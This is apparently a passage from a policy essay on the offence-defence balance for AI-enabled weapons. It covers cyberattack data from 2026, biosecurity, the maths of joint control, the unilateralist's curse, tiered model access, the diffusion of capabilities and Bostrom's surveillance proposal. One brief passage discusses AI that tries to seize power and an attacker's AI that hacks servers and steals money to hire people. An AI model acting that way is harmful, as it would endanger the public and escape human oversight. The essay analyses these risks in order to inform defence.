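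In the other model, an invader can concentrate forces at one point, while a defender who doesn't know where the attack will come must guard the whole border. If both armies are small, the defender is spread too thin to stop the attacker from breaking through. As both grow, the defender can eventually fill the entire front, and the attack fails because holding a position is easier than taking one. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany invaded through the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done better with twice the resources on both sides.

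The pattern appears whenever four conditions hold:

1. A fully defended point is safe.
2. With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
3. With less investment, the attacker can find gaps.
4. The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets it, because interceptors interfere with one another, but they think swarms of defensive drones might.

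The zero-day model is encouraging for a peaceful majority because it treats everyone who wants to fix the software as a single defender whose efforts add up. But it includes only one attacker. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws and the defenders find 990 of them. An attacker who finds ten flaws at random can expect only 0.1 of them to be zero-days, the flaws that the defenders missed. A hundred such attackers searching separately would together find about six of the ten zero-days. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. Real programmers add them all the time, so defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them.

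Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work, but their second condition suggests asking whether defenders could cover every point of attack. Defenders who need a separate vaccine for each pathogen never can, because an attacker can make a new pathogen. Covering every point is more realistic with clean indoor air, good masks and isolation of the sick, which work against many diseases. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* raises the concern that human bodies are a "roughly fixed and very vulnerable attack surface", even if defences for infrastructure keep up with attacks. But a fixed surface is easier to cover than a growing one, since an airborne disease always has to reach people through the air.

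### Whether defence must cost more than attack

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* claims that spending on defence has to grow exponentially as threats and attackers multiply, while spending on attack grows only linearly. Attackers can concentrate on whatever the defenders have neglected. For instance, it is much cheaper to start two pandemics at once than to prepare for several. An attacker can also defeat hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of missile interceptors by building more missiles, building faster ones, or hiding the bomb in a shipping container.

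Missile defence should be one of the best cases for this claim, and Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a formula for it. If *A* missiles attack a ship that fires *D* interceptors, divided evenly among them, and each interceptor has a chance *P* of destroying its target, then

expected hits = *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

where *Q* is the chance that a missile hits the ship if no interceptor destroys it. Suppose *P* is 50% and *Q* is 100%. To keep expected hits below one, the ship needs 40 interceptors against ten missiles, 700 against 100 missiles and 10,000 against 1,000. When the attack grows 100-fold, the defence has to grow 250-fold. Defence therefore gets more expensive faster than attack does, but nothing like exponentially. Exponential growth would mean something like doubling the number of interceptors for every extra missile.

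The claim that defence costs grow exponentially with the number of threats is too strong as a general rule. Costs could grow that way if every combination of threats needed its own defence, because ten threats can combine in 1,023 ways, but most combinations do not need one. For example, a hospital facing two pandemics at once needs more beds and staff, but the same masks may work against both.

However, the post's argument needs only that an attacker can cheaply exceed any defence society can afford, whether or not the cost of defence grows exponentially. The post also argues that solving one problem may not solve the next. It says that wastewater monitoring, DNA order screening and customer checks might deal with most bioweapons, but that outbreak plans would probably start to fail against "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

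Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, call a similar point the *single domain theorem*. If attackers can win in one domain, and winning there is enough to take over the world, good defences everywhere else don't help. They write mainly about AI that tries to seize power, but the same reasoning applies to mass killing.

They still favour many layers of imperfect defence, often called the Swiss cheese model because each slice covers the holes in the others. Suppose an attacker can choose among five kinds of attack, each with four layers of defence against it. If every layer stops 90% of the attempts that reach it, one attempt in 10,000 gets through. If the layers against one kind of attack stop only 50%, about 6% of attempts of that kind get through. Like Tyre's aggressor, an attacker who knows this will choose the weak spot. The "theorem" is true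 almost by definition, and the dispute is about whether such a weak spot exists and whether attackers could find it.

Otto and SammyDMartin also point out that attackers can break the law and defenders usually can't. An attacker's AI can hack into servers and steal money to hire people. A police AI could act only on its own territory and only after somebody had committed a crime. Defenders also have advantages, such as public trust and legal access to money. They conclude that the overall balance remains uncertain.

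### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Computer security offers the best current evidence, because attackers and defenders already have similar AI. Defenders have several long-run advantages. They can search their own software for flaws before releasing it, share fixes with everyone, and in some cases prove mathematically that a program does what it should. If AI tools lead both sides to the same flaws, the defender's advantage in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is even greater. The forum post, which is otherwise pessimistic about defence, describes cryptography as a classic case where defence wins. But the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December show that defenders sometimes have to replace even the cryptography they use.

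The short run looks worse for defenders. In September 2026, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that they cannot use AI as freely as attackers can, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's AI can easily tell whether it has succeeded, because the break-in either works or doesn't. A defender's AI gets no such clear signal. It also acts on live systems, where a bad patch can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so someone has to weigh each step and take responsibility for it.

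This is a serious problem for equal empowerment because it means the same tool can help an attacker more than a defender. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) adds another reason. In its model of the cyber arms race, attackers' AI both strengthens their attacks and makes defenders' AI less effective. The second effect is zero when defenders have no AI and grows as they invest in more. Additional defensive effort still helps, but attackers' AI offsets part of the gain.

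When Chismon wrote, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in attacks since September. The attackers used automated hacking tools that security testers had developed for defensive work, and ran them on cheap open models or on other models through illegally resold access. Restricting open-weight models would therefore have blocked one of the attackers' two ways of getting a model.

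The NCSC also reported that attackers were exploiting old kinds of weakness with tools that were easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Attacks still rose, because many organisations do not follow good practice. Hirshleifer's dike explains this better than a count of defenders and attackers does. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a related point about organisations that lag behind in security. Large technology firms can pay for the best defences, and some of the benefit reaches their customers, but many of those customers also run their own software, which they have to protect themselves.

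The old weaknesses may not be the main problem for long. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC announced on 1 December that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC advised organisations to connect less to the internet and install patches within hours.

Recovering quickly from attacks may be more valuable than blocking every one. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) compares defenders who can only look for weaknesses with defenders who can also pay to recover faster. When attacks are very cheap, the best policy in the model puts all the extra money into recovery. This cuts the expected time that systems spend under an attacker's control by about 60% and the defenders' total costs by almost 40%.

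That result is hopeful for computers, because an owner can restore a hacked system from a backup. But an attack on hospitals or power supplies might kill people before the repairs are finished, and a pathogen certainly would kill people, although a faster response could limit the number of deaths.

### Why biology is harder

Experts who compare attack and defence in biology are more pessimistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it. The report also warns that defensive AI research can help attackers. Otto and SammyDMartin rate biology as strongly favouring attack and cyber as moderately so, though they call their ratings speculative.

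Better AI may not be enough for defenders if harm is harder to cure than to cause. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker model.

The COVID-19 pandemic showed how well the world can defend itself when almost everyone wants to. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccine 326 days later. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that vaccines prevented almost 20 million deaths in their first year of use. A few companies and governments were responsible for most of this success, and billions of people contributed by taking the vaccine.

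The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million deaths, directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021. No one has been shown to have tried to make that pandemic worse, as an attacker might. Delay is especially dangerous with a disease that spreads. If cases double every four days, an outbreak that goes unnoticed for 40 days grows about a thousandfold. A software company can send a patch to a billion devices within days, but at the end of 2021 only about half the world's people had received a full initial course of vaccine.

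The *Global Health Security Index* (2021) also found preparedness weak, giving 195 countries an average score of 38.9 out of 100 and placing none in the top tier. Even these scores are a poor guide to what happens in a real outbreak, because a country that has laboratories and plans may not use them well. The United States ranked first, and more than a million Americans have died of COVID-19.

Government support for defence can also disappear. In August 2025 the US government began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although the technology had produced some of the fastest-developed vaccines of the Covid-19 pandemic. A million people with home laboratories could not easily have replaced those projects, because large trials and factories need money and organisation. For now, the peaceful majority's defence against disease depends heavily on a few institutions.

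### What armed bystanders can teach

Guns are one of the few technologies that already give many ordinary people roughly equal capacity to harm and to defend, so American data offer a rough test of whether armed defenders stop armed attackers.

An FBI study found 160 incidents between 2000 and 2013 in which someone was actively trying to kill people in a populated place. Armed people other than police ended five of them by exchanging fire with the attacker, and in four of those five they were security guards. Unarmed citizens ended 21 by restraining the attacker.

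The Crime Prevention Research Center, which supports gun rights, estimates that armed citizens stopped about a third of attacks from 2014 to 2021. The share is about 4% based on the FBI's figures, but the center argues that the FBI misses many cases. Neither figure includes attacks that never happened because the attacker feared armed victims.

Easier access to guns may increase attacks as well as help people defend against them. A review by Hepburn and Hemenway (2004) found that places with more guns tend to have more homicides, though the studies could not prove that the guns were the cause. RAND's *The Science of Gun Policy* (2023) found good evidence that laws making it easier to carry a concealed gun increase homicides, but inconclusive evidence about their effect on mass shootings.

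Armed bystanders stop a third of attacks by the higher estimate and 4% by the lower. A 50% rise in attempts would cancel the benefit in the first case, and a rise of about 4% would cancel it in the second. Going from ten holders to a million, at the same risk per holder, would multiply attempts by 100,000, far more than either rise.

The comparison also makes equal empowerment look safer than it is, because a mass shooting is unusually easy for bystanders to interrupt. They can see who the attacker is, the killing takes minutes, and stopping it halfway saves everyone who hasn't yet been shot. Someone who releases a pathogen may be far away before the first victim feels ill, and the disease keeps spreading after the police arrest the attacker. Having the same weapon as the attacker, which can help a bystander stop a gunman, doesn't help anyone stop an epidemic.

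## Sharing decisions without spreading weapons

*Joint control* is an alternative to having many holders or few. People can use a capability only if several of them agree, so many people can have a say over a weapon that none of them can use alone. For example, two officers in an American missile crew have to turn their keys at the same time to launch, although the president can order the launch without anyone's consent.

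Suppose five people each have a 1% chance of wanting to attack in a given year, and that what one wants has no bearing on what the others want. If any of them can act alone, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. If three must agree, at least three have to want an attack in the same year. The chance that a particular three all want one is one in a million, and there are ten ways to pick three people out of five, so the risk is about 1 in 100,000. In general, if *n* people share control, *k* of them must agree and each has a small chance *p* of wanting to attack,

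risk ≈ (number of ways to pick *k* people from *n*) × *p*^*k*

Requiring more people to agree also makes it harder to use the capability for good reasons, such as stopping someone else's attack. Suppose each of the five has a 10% chance of being unreachable or wrongly refusing whenever there is a good reason to use it.

| How many of the five must agree | Yearly risk of an attack | Chance that a justified use goes ahead |
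|---|---|---|
| One | 4.9% | practically 100% |
| Two | 1 in 1,000 | 99.95% |
| Three | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |
| Four | 1 in 20 million | 92% |
| All five | 1 in 10 billion | 59% |

Requiring three people to agree makes an attack about 5,000 times less likely than letting anyone act alone, even if the group stays the same size and its members are no better as people. The requirement blocks only about 1% of justified uses.

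Joint control protects people only from weapons that somebody can lock up. A government can put a bomb behind two locks, but it can't do the same with a plague that anyone could make from ordinary supplies.

### When the people who must agree are not independent

The 1 in 100,000 figure holds only if the five people decide independently. They might not, because one of them might threaten the others, they might share an ideology, or a single faction might have appointed them all. The next table keeps each person's average chance of wanting to attack at 1%.

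| How the five are linked | Risk if any one can act | Risk if three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 4.9% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Anyone who wants to attack has a 10% chance of coercing each of the others | 4.9% | 1 in 360 |
| One year in 1,000, an ideology or a war turns all five at once | 4.5% | 1 in 1,000 |
| There is a 10% chance that a violent faction picked all five | 4.1% | 1 in 1,200 |
| All five always want the same thing | 1% | 1% |

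*In the faction row, each faction member has a 10% yearly chance of wanting to attack, and nobody else would.*

In the three middle rows, joint control makes an attack roughly 20 to 50 times less likely, not 5,000 times. That is still a large benefit, but adding more people increases it little. If some event makes everyone willing to attack at once in one year out of 1,000, the yearly risk cannot fall below 1 in 1,000, even if fifty people must agree. Choosing people who answer to different institutions and whom no single person can dismiss helps more than adding people. If politics tends to promote ruthless people, choosing all five from the top of one government is a particularly bad idea.

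The Soviet Union assigned its three nuclear briefcases to three different offices, yet the plotters of August 1991 at one point held all of them. Vasili Arkhipov's refusal on the Soviet submarine, if it happened as reported, is better evidence for joint control, because he was under the same pressure as the captain and still judged differently.

### Well-meaning people who act alone

Letting everyone act alone is dangerous even if they all want to do good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that can each cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead. The most optimistic country has decided for everyone, and the more countries there are, the more likely the most optimistic one is to be wrong.

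In their model, an action has a true value *V*, and each of *N* people estimates that value with some random error. Each acts if their own estimate is above zero. If the action is harmful, so that *V* is negative,

chance that somebody acts = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

where *F*(*x*) is the chance that one person's error is smaller than *x*. Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone makes the mistake 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that somebody does is about 50%, and with twenty it is 97%.

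One real case comes from the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether that did harm. They are more confident that Thomas Austin did harm when he released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't, and his rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

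Majority voting greatly reduces the problem. With five people and the same errors, somebody takes the harmful action 58% of the time if any one of them can act alone, but only 3% of the time if three must agree. Majority voting also rarely blocks a good action. If the action's true value is +1, at least three of the five approve it 97% of the time. Requiring all five to agree lowers that to 42%. This is the same curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic person decides. Bostrom and his co-authors give the vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example of this reversed curse.

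People can also correct for the curse without a vote, by asking what it would mean if they were the only one in favour. In a version of the model where good and bad actions are equally common, each of two people should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse isn't a flaw of group action in general, since people who know they are fallible will act cautiously. That is true, but it offers little protection from someone who is sure of being right. Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends acting without society's consent. Science owes a lot to people whom a committee would have stopped, but this defence is much weaker for an action that could kill millions, because nobody can learn from the mistake and try again.

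The danger of acting alone depends on the action. It makes sense to require several people to approve the use of a weapon and to let any one of them stop it. But it is better if one worried doctor can raise the alarm about an outbreak, since a false alarm usually does far less harm than a missed epidemic.

### Political control over a few AI systems

Some people who expect AI to make terrible weapons cheap want to apply joint control to whole countries. Governments would allow only a few extremely capable AI systems, and the public would share control of them instead of everyone having their own. Supporters argue that nobody can recall a released model, so defences against every cheap weapon it could design must be in place before its release. Installing those defences takes time, so even someone who thinks defence will eventually win must accept a period when few people control the strongest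 AI.

The public could share control of the AI by having a legislature vote on what it should pursue, or by having the AI consult digital stand-ins for the voters. The danger of a coup would probably be greatest early on, when the leaders of the project know far more about it than legislators do, so legislators would need to see the work for themselves. Developers could also train the AI to refuse certain orders, no matter who gives them.

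That last idea may be the most important of these, because a ruler with an obedient AI no longer needs soldiers and officials who might refuse. A vote of 535 members of Congress protects nobody if a dozen engineers can change the AI's instructions without them. The arithmetic depends on how many people must cooperate before the machinery works. Members who vote in two party blocs are much closer to two independent decision-makers than to 535.

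This proposal does not address competition between countries. Even if the American and Chinese publics each controlled their own country's AI perfectly, the two countries could still race each other or go to war.

### Giving different people different access

AI companies already restrict their strongest models, though more loosely than joint control would. In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

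This *tiered access* began in April, when Anthropic sent a preview of Mythos to defenders at about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). On 9 June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the first version for general use and a less restricted one for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

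Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws shows why even a short head start can help. In the example with ten flaws, an attacker can expect 2.5 zero-days when each side has found five, but only 0.5 if the defender has found nine by the time the attacker finds five. But the defender also has to fix the flaws in time, and 150 organisations are a small part of what needs defending. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call such programmes important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies remain poorly defended.

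The safeguards also hinder honest users. In June, Anthropic said that Fable 5 passed queries on some topics to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that some of these queries were harmless. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by August the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85% but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

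Unlike joint control, tiered access lets each approved user act alone. Suppose 150 organisations each give 100 people a model that is all they need to make a biological weapon. At Righetti's assumed rate for biologists with laboratory doctorates, these 15,000 users would attempt an attack about once every 220 years, and a million users would attempt one about every three years. Vetting may lower the rate further, but a verification programme would approve a biodefence researcher like Bruce Ivins. Criminals can also use resold access, as some did in the autumn's cyberattacks.

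Asawa and Gonzalez object that private companies decide which outside researchers see their models, what those researchers may study and when to cut them off. They point to medicine, where a company develops a drug but regulators and outside scientists help decide whether it is safe. Governments can also cut off access. In June the US government issued a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though access to Fable 5 later resumed, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. So a company and a government could each shut out users, which is different from requiring both to agree before anyone could use the model.

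### How long a restriction can last

Restricting one company's model works only until somebody else has an equally capable one. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to match it for a tenth of the cost. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the cost of reaching a given capability level falls about 1,000-fold in five years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $100,000 in five years and $100 in ten.

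The same progress makes the leaders' next models better, so the leaders can stay ahead and perhaps use their lead for defence. They lose this advantage when more capability stops being useful. Mass killing has an obvious limit, since an attacker who can already kill everyone gains nothing from a better model.

Some dangerous tools may never require much computing power to build. Training AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Rules that apply only to the largest training runs would not cover a biological tool of that size.

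Governments also hope to find and control large training runs by watching data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes methods that make this harder. Copies of a model can train in different places and exchange their results up to 500 times less often than before, so ordinary internet connections are fast enough. In one run over the internet, the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Volunteers could therefore train a model together with no central site to inspect or shut down, and someone hiding from regulators could split a large run among several cloud companies.

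In 2025 the models trained by decentralised methods had about ten billion parameters and did worse than ordinary models of that size. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead, partly because they can adopt the same methods. So decentralised training threatens attempts to keep an old capability secret more than it threatens the leaders' position.

For now, open-weight models are the quickest way for a capability to spread. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading closed models, and that Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The lag in cyber capability is longer, at six to seven months, according to Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (summarised by Mantell and Stewart in *The Epoch Brief*, October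 2026).

The gap between open and closed models may be shrinking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at 4.4 months in September, based on the length of tasks the models can complete. It also found that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This is a rough guide at best, because Mozilla supports open models and trends in AI often change.

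These lags start when a company releases a model, so withholding the model for a few months first gives defenders more time. A downloadable model may also need expensive hardware to run. But a restriction that depends on the capabilities of the best closed models probably lasts months rather than years, and even seven months is less time than the first COVID-19 vaccines took.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

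In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, accepts that AI could help terrorists kill millions but doubts that anyone can restrict it indefinitely. She argues that the most advanced systems always need enormous computing clusters, but any fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, keeps getting cheaper. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would at first watch enrichment plants but eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

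Toner therefore treats the time between a capability's appearance in the best models and its wide spread as an *adaptation buffer*, during which society could prepare by screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring and working on vaccines that protect against many viruses at once. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at predicting dangerous abilities, so that preparations start sooner. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called for adaptation to complement restrictions on AI systems.

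A restriction then has to last only until the defences are ready, so it requires much less concentrated power than a permanent one would. It also serves people who favour equal empowerment better than an immediate release would, because they need good defences to exist before everyone has the means to attack.

The plan depends on somebody using the buffer time well. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, but the United States cut mRNA vaccine projects that same year. Kapoor and Narayanan also prefer resilience to restriction, and they concede that resilience requires many agencies to work together, which American government does badly. They still consider restriction more brittle, because one breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat it and leave an unprepared society exposed.

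Toner herself isn't confident the buffers will be long enough. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much more dangerous, or several threats might arrive at once. If there is no affordable defence against a weapon, extra time will only delay an attack.

### Watching everyone

Bostrom considers what could protect people in that case. If the weapon is easy to make from ingredients found everywhere, and some people don't fear punishment, the police have to stop every attacker before the attack. He calls this *preventive policing*, and his extreme version of it is the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag", which hangs around the neck and has cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings in real time and alerts a "freedom officer" to anything suspicious. The officer can then question the wearer or send a police unit or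 a drone.

Bostrom suggests that a system for watching everyone could soon be affordable. At $140 per person per year, covering all eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion, or less than 1% of the world's output.

It would have to be extremely accurate, though. Suppose the apocalyptic residual is 8,000 people. If the system misses 1% of them, 80 attackers remain. Civilization might survive if each destroys a city, but not if each releases a plague that kills billions. If the system also wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000, that adds up to 800,000 people, or about 100 for every real attacker. Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up 100 innocent people to stop each attacker.

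Every country would need such a system, because an attacker sheltered by a country that refused could kill people everywhere. Bostrom therefore pairs preventive policing with much stronger global governance, which would also have to keep governments from attacking one another. Domestic surveillance would not prevent those attacks, and he notes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their own people.

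An obvious objection is that such a system would itself concentrate power dangerously. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could help a despotic regime put down rebellions, and that a world government would be a single point of failure if a harmful ideology took it over. Even a system kept switched off until an emergency would be a step towards what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone could later use it for other purposes. Waiting until a danger appears may not work, since the system would take years to build and the warning might come only days before an attack. Bostrom adds that building a system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. But its builders can't choose who will run it in fifty years, and by then the public would have nowhere private to organise against those people.

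Bostrom does not judge overall whether the world should build such a system, but he suggests a safeguard called *structured transparency*. The system would work only if several independent parties gave permission, and each official would see only the information they need.

This is joint control again, and surveillance worsens its main weakness, which is that people can be coerced into agreeing. Somebody who gains access to the recordings can learn the secrets of everyone whose permission the system requires and blackmail them. In the example of five people of whom three must agree, a 10% chance of coercing each of the others gave a yearly risk of 1 in 360. If surveillance raised that chance to 50%, the risk would be about 1 in 30, not much lower than if any one of the five could act alone.
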